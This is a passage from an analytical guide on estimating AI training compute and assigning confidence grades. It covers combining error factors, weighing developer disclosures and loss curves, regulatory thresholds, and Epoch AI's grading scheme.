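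The original interval was too narrow because it accounted only for the scatter of the reference models around the fitted line, and not for the other scoring rules Li might reasonably have chosen. Any interval taken directly from a regression can have the same weakness, including one from benchmark imputation.

The revised version still has two other problems. It underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and the earlier Opus 4.5 at 892 billion, a drop that Li attributes to more frequent refusals. The line is also based on only two reference models above about one trillion parameters, where many leading closed models appear to be.

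Even a perfect parameter count from Li's method would not be enough to estimate training compute. A mixture-of-experts model stores facts across all its experts, so the method tracks total parameters, but the operation count depends on active ones. The active share was 9% in DeepSeek-V2, 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 and 100% in Llama 3.1 405B. The number of training tokens would also have to be estimated separately.

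### Combining the errors

Most estimates have several uncertain inputs, and the analyst needs one error factor for the result. Suppose a hardware-based estimate has 90% factors of 1.2 for the number of chips, 1.3 for time, 1.3 for utilisation and 2 for number format. If the central guess for utilisation is 39%, a factor of 1.3 gives a range of about 30% to 50%.

Independent errors partly cancel, so the analyst takes the base-ten logarithm of each of the four factors, squares the logarithms, adds the squares, takes the square root and raises 10 to the result. Simply multiplying the factors gives 4.1, which would be right only if every input were wrong by its full amount in the same direction.

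| Input | 90% factor | Logarithm | Squared | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.2 | 0.079 | 0.006 | 5% |
| Time | 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.013 | 11% |
| Utilisation | 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.013 | 11% |
| Number format | 2 | 0.301 | 0.091 | 74% |
| Combined | 2.2 | 0.350 | 0.123 | 100% |

The combined factor is about 2.2, or about 1.5 without the uncertainty about the number format. The largest error dominates because the errors are squared before they are added, so resolving the number format is the best use of the analyst's time. Learning the exact number of chips, the training time and the utilisation would reduce the factor only to 2.

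The method assumes that each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, but the error from the number format doesn't. The developer used one format or another, so the estimate is either about right or off by a factor of two. It may be more honest to publish two estimates, each with an error factor of 1.5, and say which seems more likely.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, and they often aren't. If one source overstated both the time and the utilisation, the two factors of 1.3 multiply to 1.7 instead of combining to 1.45. The errors are also linked when an analyst guesses the number of training tokens from the number of parameters, as Vladimir Nesov did for Claude Opus 4. A factor of 1.5 for the parameters then becomes 2.25 for the compute, where two independent factors of 1.5 would have given about 1.8.

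Errors can also offset each other. If a leak gives the total chip hours correctly, an overestimate of the number of chips comes with an underestimate of the time by the same factor, and the product is still right. Similarly, if the analyst assumes FP8 for DeepSeek-V3, the peak speed doubles but the utilisation against that peak halves. If the analyst knows how the format and the utilisation are linked, treating them as independent will exaggerate the uncertainty.

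By the same arithmetic, the obscure-facts method currently offers little for estimating training compute. Li's factor of 3.2 for total parameters combines with factors of 2 for the active share and 2 for the number of tokens to give about 4.6, before allowing for the choice of scoring rule. Both factors of 2 seem optimistic for a closed model.

### How well the methods agree

Erben and colleagues report a comparison, based on Epoch AI's data, of operation counts and hardware-based estimates for 23 models for which both were possible. The two differed by 1.4× on average, with an R² of 0.897. R² measures how closely one set of estimates follows the other, and 1 would be a perfect fit.

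The average gap is more informative than the R², because two methods can correlate closely across models of widely varying size even if one is always twice as high. If 1.4× is the typical size of the gap and the gaps follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, about nine in ten should be within a factor of two. That fits earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite, in which the two methods differed by at most 2×, even when analysts had to guess some inputs.

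This is reassuring about models with good documentation, but much less so about closed ones, because the comparison included only models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The methods can also agree without confirming each other, if the utilisation figure was itself derived from an operation count.

When the two results differ, Erben and colleagues recommend reporting their harmonic mean, which is two divided by the sum of the reciprocals. They say this makes the measurement more robust but do not explain why they prefer it to other averages. For estimates of 4×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the harmonic mean is 5.7×10^25 and the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 6.3×10^25.

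The geometric mean is the better choice for an analyst who thinks in ratios, because it differs from both estimates by the same factor. The harmonic mean is always closer to the lower estimate. When the methods differ by only 1.4×, the choice changes the answer by about 1%, but it could still matter near a legal threshold. With estimates of 8×10^24 and 1.3×10^25, the geometric mean is just above the European threshold of 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

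Either mean gives both estimates equal weight, which makes little sense if one is accurate to 10% and the other only to a factor of two. A large gap also usually has a cause worth finding. For DeepSeek-V3, the hardware method with the FP8 peak and 40% utilisation gives 7.6×10^24 FLOP, while the operation count gives 3.7×10^24. Their geometric mean, 5.3×10^24, is 40% too high. An analyst who investigated the gap would find the mismatch between peak and utilisation, and correcting it would give 3.8×10^24.

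## Weighing what the developer discloses

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to estimate its pre-training compute to within about 10%. If the company had released only the cost of the run, their estimates could easily have been off by a factor of three.

The table ranks the usual kinds of disclosure by the error that remains after an analyst uses them. The factors are rough. They refer to the 90% interval and assume the developer told the truth.

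| Disclosure | What the analyst gains | Remaining error factor |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Two ways to calculate the total | About 1.1 |
| A bare FLOP figure | A total, often without a definition | 1.3 if the scope is clear, 2 or more if not |
| The cost of the run | Chip-hours, after guessing a price | About 3 |
| A ratio to an earlier model | A multiple of another estimate | Slightly more than for the earlier model |
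| An upper bound | A ceiling | Depends on the earlier estimate |
| Company-wide spending or power | A loose ceiling on all runs together | Often 10 or more |
| Pre-training loss | Hints about which models share a base | Almost unchanged |
| Silence | Nothing | 10 to 30 |

### Totals, ratios and budgets

Besides making an estimate more precise, full inputs let an analyst recount the total under another definition, which a bare total doesn't allow. If the developer of the invented model with three correct totals announced only "5×10^25 FLOP", readers couldn't tell that the figure left out more than half of the compute that the European Commission would count.

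An estimate based on a ratio to an earlier model's compute includes any error in the estimate for that model. Suppose a developer says that its new model took ten times the compute of the last one, and the estimate for the last one has an error factor of 3. Rounding in the "ten" might add an independent factor of 1.5, for a combined error factor of about 3.2. An analyst who later halves the older estimate has to halve the newer one too.

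Readers can also mistake a ratio of effective compute for a ratio of raw compute. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations. If a new method needs a third of the operations to reach the same result, 10^26 FLOP with that method counts as 3×10^26 FLOP of effective compute. In the thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the pre-training improvements of 2026 provide about this threefold gain. A developer that advertises ten times the effective compute of its last model may therefore have performed only about three times as many operations.

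Companies that sell shares to the public have to report their spending, as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did when they listed in Hong Kong in early 2026. Auditors check these accounts and false statements can bring legal liability, so they may be the most reliable numbers that a secretive developer publishes. But they reveal little about any one model. A hypothetical company that spent $100 million on research computing in a year could buy 50 million chip-hours at $2 each, the price DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate for DeepSeek-V3. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, that is about 7×10^25 FLOP for all the models the company trained that year, including its experiments and failures.

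Total power capacity sets a similar ceiling. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it had used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI isn't sure what these figures cover, but thinks they most likely refer to the peak draw of the computing equipment and probably leave out the capacity Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

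If Epoch AI is right about the first point, 0.6 gigawatts could power about 470,000 H100s. A 90-day run on all of them at 40% utilisation would use about 1.4×10^27 FLOP. No real run would have come close to that total, because OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its customers and run experiments.

### Loss curves

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish their models' pre-training loss, which they had long kept secret. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed that developers use loss to set common limits on their progress. Anthropic's Kaplan replied on 4 December with the equivalent curve for Claude.

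Loss falls as pre-training compute rises, but it also falls with better data and algorithms, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports Anthropic's figures for two models that show this. Claude Fable 5.1, released in August 2026, had a loss of 0.248. Claude Opus 5.5, from a line with smaller base models, reached 0.243 a month later. Nesov takes this as a sign that Opus 5.5 benefited from the new pre-training methods. Using loss to rank the two models by compute would probably put them in the wrong order.

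The same problem affects trends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of the models' capabilities didn't accelerate to match, and that researchers disagree about why. A sudden jump in compute is one of several possible explanations.

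Comparing the curves of different companies is even harder. OpenAI's latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has 0.237, but the companies measured them on different texts. The newsletter thezvi describes a rare case where the comparison works, in which Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test set with the same tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens) and got 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even then, two models with equal loss may have been trained with very different amounts of compute.

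Loss figures are more useful for working out which models share a pre-training run. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, although o3 is far more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have 0.279. Most likely, each company kept the same base model, or nearly the same one, and improved it with reinforcement learning. Nesov had already guessed in *model size scaling in 2023 2031* that the pre-training run behind GPT-4o also produced o3 and GPT-5.1. If so, an analyst needs only one pre-training estimate for the whole family, plus a separate allowance for each model's post-training, but an error in the shared estimate would affect every model in the family.

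Even for this use, loss figures may be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of its curve may be an artefact of the measurement, as thezvi reports. The figures could also become less trustworthy if regulators or rival companies set limits based on them. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse, for example by changing the last stage of pre-training, with almost no effect on the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this.

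### An upper bound on a named model

In early 2025, after Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, published an article on the newest models, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Mollick added the information to his article in a note, which Willison (2025) reproduced.

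An upper bound rules out every value above it, so the analyst scales up the probability of the remaining values until it again adds up to 100%. Suppose the analyst had estimated 3×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and graded it Likely, which gives a 90% interval of 3×10^24 to 3×10^26. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an upper bound of 10^26 FLOP removes about 20% of the probability. The median falls to 2.1×10^25, the top of the interval falls to about 8×10^25, and the bottom falls only slightly, from 3×10^24 to 2.6×10^24.

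That assumes the remark was an upper bound. "Would not be considered" might mean that the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, or only that it didn't belong to the class of models trained with around that much.

The cost is more informative. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours. On chips like the H100 at 40% utilisation, that comes to 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Pessimistic assumptions ($20 million, $3 an hour, 30% utilisation) give 7×10^24, and optimistic ones ($50 million, $1.50 an hour, 50%) give 6×10^25. All three results are below 10^26, and the low and high estimates are each within about a factor of three of the middle one. The estimate could still be wrong, because Anthropic may have used other chips and nobody outside the company knows which expenses the figure includes.

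### "Most" Claude models

Anthropic's statement of 4 December 2026 covers many more models but gives less detail about each. Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that "Most of the Claude models we released this year" took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that many took considerably less. Kaplan made the same claim in a post that day.

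The most detailed reply came from Nesov, who had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 FLOP to pre-train. He gave no interval, so the table assumes a factor of ten either way, as for an estimate that Epoch AI grades Likely. It shows how the guess would change if Anthropic had named this model as below the line, and how it would change if the analyst knew only that "most" models are below the line and took that to mean a 70% chance for this one.

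| What the analyst knows | Median (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier guess only | 3×10^26 | 3×10^25 to 3×10^27 |
| This model took less than 10^26 | 5.3×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 to 9.5×10^25 |
| There is a 70% chance that it took less than 10^26 | 7.2×10^25 | 1.5×10^25 to 1.4×10^27 |

If the developer had given a bound on the named model, the interval would have shrunk from a factor of 100 to a factor of 8. With "most" in the disclosure, the median falls almost as far as it would have with that bound, but the interval still spans a factor of about 100. The analyst therefore has no good reason to award a better grade, even though the best guess has changed a great deal.

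The 70% figure would suit a model picked at random from Anthropic's 2026 releases, but analysts usually care about the largest models, which are the most likely exceptions. Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Most analysts would have assumed that a small model such as Haiku 5.5 took less than 10^26 FLOP anyway. The statement mainly affects estimates for the models in between, such as the earlier Opus versions.

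Nesov's revision shows how a single bound can force changes to seemingly unrelated assumptions. He had guessed the model's size partly from what Anthropic appeared to earn by running it for customers. A model with fewer active parameters is cheaper to run, so it should have earned more. To keep the numbers consistent, Nesov had to assume that Anthropic's chips ran at about 40% of capacity when serving customers, instead of 60 to 70%.

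He also switched his assumption about the training format from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers, which chips process about half as fast. His hardware estimate therefore only halved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, while his FLOP estimate fell by a factor of four.

Nesov also lowered his forecast for future models. He had expected a 2027 frontier model to take about 6×10^27 FLOP to pre-train, but he now guesses 1.5×10^27 FLOP for the large model that Anthropic plans to start pre-training in January 2027.

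### What a self-report is worth

Anthropic measured the compute itself and has the training logs, so it should know each model's total to within a few tens of per cent. An error of that size wouldn't matter for a model well below 10^26. But its claim included no figure for any model, and outsiders can't check it.

The definition of training compute is a bigger source of doubt. backslashN reports a clarification, also posted on X, that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning, which brings them close to California's definition. It is less clear whether they include the compute used to generate synthetic data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists synthetic data with experiments and reinforcement learning as work that still takes enormous amounts of compute. If Anthropic used older models to generate much of its training text and left that compute out, some of its models could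 be below 10^26 by its own count and above it by the Commission's.

Continued pre-training causes a similar problem. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes continue pre-training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 FLOP to pre-train one model, then another 5×10^25 to turn it into the next. The second model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP in total, but a developer that reported only the latest run would give 5×10^25.

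A developer can benefit from a low number. If all its models are below 10^26, it escapes California's rules for frontier models. A low number also makes Anthropic look efficient, and McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he concedes that it can't see their data. The statement also supports Anthropic's policy arguments, since the company wants regulators to consider capabilities and not only the size of a training run.

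Other facts make the claim more credible. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and that McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most. A company that wanted to escape regulation would hardly ask for this. He also said publishing the information would help Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic had recently listed its shares, and thezvi thought securities law might keep it from publishing its loss curve until a quiet period ended on 14 December, because investors can sue over what a newly listed company says or leaves out. Anthropic published ten days before that date, and its lawyers probably read the text closely first.

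Other companies may prefer a high number. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that it had an advantage over Anthropic because it had added computing capacity faster, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). An analyst should treat a figure given in that setting as a likely upper bound and check whether it covers one training run or the whole company.

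On balance, Anthropic's claim is probably true under a definition close to California's, but even a small doubt about a bound brings back much of the range that the bound removed. Suppose Anthropic had named the model in the table, and an analyst saw a 10% chance that the bound failed under the definition in use. The median would rise only from 5.3×10^25 to 5.8×10^25, but the top of the 90% interval would rise from 9.5×10^25 to 4.4×10^26, well above California's threshold.

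### The Commission's 30% margin

European law requires providers to report their training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider may estimate it by any method, as long as it judges the result to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure and documents its assumptions. A provider that reports 8×10^24 FLOP therefore judges the true total to be between 5.6×10^24 and 1.04×10^25, a range that extends above the 10^25 threshold. The whole range stays below the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7×10^24.

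A 30% margin is strict by outsiders' standards. Two worked examples in the guidelines' annex, models B and H, assume 50% utilisation. If the chips had achieved only 30%, the true total would be 40% below the reported one, which is outside the margin. With a 50% assumption, the estimate passes only if true utilisation was between 35% and 65%. Meta's Llama 3 runs, at 38 to 43%, would fall within that range. DeepSeek-V3 would too if the provider measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak, but not against the 8-bit peak, where it was only about 20%.

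A provider can measure its own utilisation, so it has little excuse for assuming a figure. It can also count operations, which usually brings the error for pre-training below 10%. That margin is harder to meet for compute the provider didn't control, such as the compute another company used to generate a private dataset that the provider bought. In such cases, the documented assumptions may be more useful to a regulator than the total, because they show which inputs the provider guessed.

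The rule relies on the provider's own judgement of its accuracy. Any test of a declared total has to come from somewhere else.

### Checking a declaration

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare a hardware-based estimate with an operation count and treat a gap of more than 10× as a warning. This limit is generous, since the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. It would catch large mistakes, such as using DeepSeek-V3's total parameters instead of its active ones, which gives an operation count about 16 times the hardware-based estimate. Using the 8-bit peak speed only doubles the hardware-based estimate, so that mistake would not trigger a warning. A regulator could reasonably start asking questions at a gap of 3×.

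Neither limit would stop a developer that falsified both sets of inputs. Suppose a model took 5×10^25 FLOP to train and the developer divided both the token count and the chip-hours by six before reporting them. Both methods would then give the same estimate of about 8×10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

Catching that kind of fraud requires records that the developer can't edit. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has records of how many it supplied and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest using these records, but some developers own their data centres, and others rent from several providers and could leave one out. The records also don't show whether the chips were training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions.

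Energy use is another check on declared compute. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would consume about 10 gigawatt-hours. If a site used 60 gigawatt-hours during a run declared as 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to explain the other 50. The explanation might be innocent, such as another project in the same building. Newer chips do more work per unit of energy, so the regulator has to know which chips were there. The comparison would also omit any site that the developer never mentioned.

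These checks make lying harder, because the developer has to keep several sets of records consistent, some of which belong to other companies. They are better at catching careless errors than deliberate fraud by a developer that hides a whole cluster.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, who would test models before release. If their agreements allowed it, these evaluators could check a declared compute total against the training logs in an afternoon.

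METR's 2026 review of Anthropic is a rough precedent for having an outside evaluator confirm a compute figure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, and that METR reached its own conclusions. Anthropic redacted much of the published report. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. If an evaluator confirmed a compute figure under the same conditions, the public would have to trust the evaluator without seeing the inputs.

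### How disclosure is changing

Developers have become more secretive about the inputs that matter most for these estimates. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they publish about their main models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average may have fallen partly because the index added questions and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

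OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more in late 2026, but mostly about how good their models are. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share loss data, and Pachocki said that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Both companies accepted that disadvantage because they wanted shared measures for slowing AI development. Measures chosen for that purpose leave out the parameters, tokens and chips that an estimator would ask for. Of the new disclosures, only Anthropic's "most" concerns the number of operations.

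Stock-market listings may prove more useful to estimators. Anthropic is now a public company in the United States, so it will have to publish regular accounts, as MiniMax and Z.ai do in Hong Kong. If those accounts separate computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, analysts will have an audited ceiling on Anthropic's training compute for each reporting period.

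## Assigning the grade

Each grade in Epoch AI's database stands for a 90% interval and has a rule about the supporting evidence. Once an analyst has a central estimate and a 90% error factor, grading mostly means rounding that factor up to the nearest grade.

| Grade | 90% interval | Lowest to highest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | About 3× either way | 10× | The developer reported the figure or all its inputs, or the analyst had to make only a small assumption |
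| Likely | 10× either way | 100× | A missing detail could change the result by more than 3× |
| Speculative | About 31× either way | 1,000× | Almost entirely credible ranges for key inputs that the developer did not report |
| Unknown | None | None | Too little for even a speculative estimate |

The widths are half an order of magnitude, one order, and one and a half orders. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* lists two more labels that describe the state of a record. "Wrong" marks an estimate that staff know is incorrect and have queued for correction, and "Unverified" marks one that nobody has assessed yet.

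In Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, an entry was Confident if the analyst had made no significant assumptions, Likely if the analyst had assumed some inputs but had most of the key information, and Speculative if several assumptions could be wrong. These grades described only how the analyst had worked, so learning the true total could not show that one was mistaken. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute redefined the grades as 90% intervals on 19 June 2024, so anyone who later learns the true total can now check whether it fell inside the interval.

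### Four examples

If a developer reports the chip type, number of chips, training time, number format and utilisation, the analyst only has to multiply, and the estimate is graded Confident. The real error is probably around 10%, but Confident is Epoch AI's highest grade. Even the 30% error that the European Commission allows providers is well within the Confident range.

An estimate is still Confident if utilisation is the only missing input, because guessing it usually adds an error of only about 1.3× either way.

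MedBERT, a model for medical records, is Epoch AI's example of the next grade down. The researchers trained it for one week on one V100, but they did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic. Epoch AI says these details could change the compute by a factor of four. A week at 125 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation comes to 3.0×10^19 FLOP, and a quarter of that is 7.6×10^18. The higher figure might be four times too high, which is outside the Confident range, so the grade is Likely.

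The width also depends on which figure the analyst publishes. The midpoint of the two figures on a logarithmic scale is 1.5×10^19 FLOP, a factor of two from each. If utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the true total would be within a factor of 2.7 of that midpoint, which would qualify as Confident. Likely is still the safer grade for MedBERT, because the typical range for utilisation comes from large runs by experienced teams, and a small team with a single chip may have had much lower utilisation.

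The estimate for GPT-4 is an example of the Speculative grade because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The arithmetic gives a range of only 1.8×10^25 to 3.4×10^25 FLOP, but a Speculative interval around a central figure of 2.5×10^25 runs from about 8×10^23 to 8×10^26. The low end is about what Meta's Llama 2-70B took, and hardly anyone believes that GPT-4 took so little. The grade therefore reflects doubt about the source more than the analyst's real range of beliefs.

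### One grade for three numbers

Each record in the database has one grade covering its training compute, parameter count and dataset size. The grade describes the least certain of these values, excluding any that are blank.

Suppose a developer reports 5×10^25 FLOP with a clear definition, but says only that it used "trillions" of tokens. If an Epoch AI analyst leaves the dataset size blank, the record stays Confident. If the analyst enters an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten, the whole record becomes Likely, which makes the compute figure look less certain even though it is known to within a few per cent.

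The reverse mistake is to assume that a good grade applies to compute when the record has no compute figure. Epoch AI's *Records* reports that, of 3,731 models, 3,535 have a confidence label but only 1,429 have a figure for training compute. At least 2,106 of the labels therefore describe something other than compute, or are labels such as Unknown.

The biology database grades DNABERT, a model trained on the human genome, as Confident. The documentation's table of examples lists the model with 16 million parameters, but the notes on its training compute use 110 million, nearly seven times as many. If 110 million is right, the listed figure is off by more than the factor of three that a Confident grade allows. Other values in the table also seem to belong to different models, so the error may be in the documentation rather than the database.

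Compute is usually the least certain of the three numbers, so the shared grade is often right for compute. To check, a reader has to find the notes on how Epoch AI calculated the compute figure and grade it separately. Those notes exist for fewer than half of the models.

### From evidence to grade

An analyst grading a new estimate, or checking someone else's, can work through six steps:

1. State which operations the figure covers.
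2. List the inputs and mark each as reported by the developer, calculated from reported facts, assumed, or second-hand.
3. Take a starting grade from the table below, according to the weakest input that the result depends on.
4. Calculate the combined 90% error factor and round it up to the next grade. If this is worse than the starting grade, use it instead.
5. Look for a second, independent method, and compare the result with similar models from the same year. Agreement can raise the grade by one level.
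6. Write down the reasons, including what evidence would change the grade.

Grading starts with what the estimate counts as training compute, because even Epoch AI's pages differ on this. Epoch AI defines training compute on one page as pre-training plus fine-tuning, but its guide to estimation puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

The analyst should also check inputs at their source. Epoch AI uses a language model to classify the number formats in its database, and found a 4% error rate in a check of 192 models. A wrong format typically makes a hardware-based estimate too high or too low by a factor of two.

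| Best evidence for the compute figure | Starting grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own total, with a clear scope | Confident | Signs that it leaves out a large phase of training |
| Every input, or every input except utilisation | Confident | An unusual chip, method or team |
| Chips and time, but no number format | Likely | An operation count that agrees |
| The cost of the run, or a ratio to a well-documented model | Likely | Doubt about what the cost or ratio includes |
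| Test scores | Speculative | Reliable facts about the hardware that agree |
| Leaked or second-hand chips and time | Speculative | Confirmation by the developer |
| Vague statements, such as "months" of training | Speculative | Any firm number for an input |
| Only the company's total computing capacity | Speculative or Unknown | Any fact about the run itself |

The rows on reported inputs, utilisation, number format and second-hand reports follow Epoch AI's rules. In its database FAQ, Epoch AI also mentions test scores, leaks and vague statements as reasons for a Speculative grade. The rows on costs, ratios and company-wide capacity go beyond those rules and are based on the usual errors in estimates made from such disclosures.

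Llama 2-70B and Claude Opus 4 are at opposite ends of the table.

| | Llama 2-70B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 70 billion, reported | 450 billion, guessed |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion, reported | 27 trillion, guessed from the parameters |
| Chips | 1.72 million A100-hours, reported | Equivalent of 25,000 H100s, guessed |
| Operation count | 8.4×10^23 FLOP | 7×10^25 FLOP |
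| Independent check | 7.7×10^23 FLOP from the hardware | None |
| Grade | Confident | Speculative |

For Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI multiplied the chip-hours by the A100's 16-bit speed and an assumed utilisation of 40%. The result is 8% below the operation count. No part of the calculation has an error close to 3×, so the grade is Confident.

The figures for Claude Opus 4 are Vladimir Nesov's revised guesses in the thread that backslashN started. His hardware figure can't be used to check the operation count, because it is part of the same set of guesses. Anthropic's statement about "most" of its 2026 models isn't enough to justify a grade of Likely. Even if Nesov's original guess was good to within a factor of ten, the interval after accounting for that statement extends to about 19 times the median, which is too wide for that grade.

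The line between Speculative and Unknown is harder to draw. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, guessed that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP, and he said that he was speculating from the company's overall compute supply. That supply limits the total but is weak evidence of how much went into one model. A Speculative grade would put Mythos between about 3×10^25 and 3×10^28. An analyst could defend that range, but readers could infer nearly as much from the developer's name and the release date. "Unknown" is the more useful label when the interval adds nothing to what readers already assume.

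### What raises a grade

A second independent method can make up for a missing input. The DNABERT paper reports 25 days of training on eight Nvidia 2080 Ti chips. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which gave 1.4×10^20 FLOP. That evidence alone would make the case much like MedBERT's. But the paper also reports the number of training steps and how much text each one used, so Epoch AI could count operations and got 8.1×10^19 FLOP. The two results differ by a factor of 1.7, and Epoch AI recorded their geometric mean and graded the entry Confident. If the researchers used 32-bit numbers, the hardware estimate would fall by about half, to 7×10^19 FLOP, and the two methods would agree even better. The operation count therefore shows that the number format can't matter much, even though it doesn't reveal which format was used.

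A grade rises when a newly published input replaces a guess. Meta said that training its Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours in total, of which the 70B model took 1.72 million. An outsider who knew only the total and assigned all of it to the 70B model would have overestimated that model's compute by a factor of 1.9.

Confirmation from the developer also helps if it is about a particular model. An estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been Speculative if Anthropic had not disclosed a cost. With that cost, the error is roughly 3× in either direction, but Likely is a better grade than Confident because it is unclear what the cost covers.

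Additional reports of a figure raise its grade only if they are independent. For example, the reports that GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 chips all seem to come from SemiAnalysis. Suppose a source is wrong one time in five. Five independent sources would all be wrong about once in 3,000 cases, but five articles that copied one source would all be wrong one time in five. The analyst therefore has to trace each report to its origin before counting it.

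Extra digits in an estimate don't justify a higher confidence grade. Epoch AI's notes give the hardware estimate for Llama 2-70B as 7.725×10^23 FLOP, but assuming 41% utilisation instead of 40% would raise it to 7.918×10^23, so only the first digit means much. The record also gives the model's utilisation as 0.4191975017, which is the result of dividing 8.1×10^23 FLOP, the average of the two estimates, by the FLOP the chips could have performed at full speed. The utilisation figure therefore appears to have been calculated from the estimate rather than taken from Meta's logs, so it can't confirm the estimate.

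### Grading the evidence separately

Other fields that publish uncertain judgements have argued for decades about whether one label is enough. The United States intelligence agencies had reason to examine the question after their flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, it was among the estimates that used the language of confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress told the agencies to evaluate how well their analysts express uncertainty, and the directive ICD 203 followed in 2007. The Director of National Intelligence approved revised standards in 2015 and again in 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

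*Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an event, expressed in seven bands from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). Confidence is how much analysts trust the basis for the judgement, given the quantity and quality of their sources and their own understanding of the subject. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. They must also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its access, its motives and the possibility of deception, and name developments that would change the judgement.

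For GPT-4, an analyst following these rules might write: "It is very likely that GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one leak."

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, defined in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Report authors choose a level by judging how strong the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree. Likelihood is a separate scale of probabilities, and under the guidance, confidence should not be read as a probability.

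IPCC authors generally use likelihood only when their confidence is high. If they can give a range but can't attach a probability to it, they state the range with a level of confidence. If they know only the order of magnitude, they give that, with a level of confidence if possible, and explain their assumptions. Epoch AI attaches a probability even to its weakest estimates. A Speculative grade means a 90% chance that the estimate is within 31× of the true value, which is a more precise claim than the evidence can support. An IPCC author would more likely write "of the order of 10^25 FLOP, low confidence".

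Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident, and that estimates stick too closely to earlier values. They suggest that each member write down their view of the uncertainty before any discussion. Two analysts grading the same compute estimate could easily do this, and if they disagreed, that would be a good reason to pick the lower grade.

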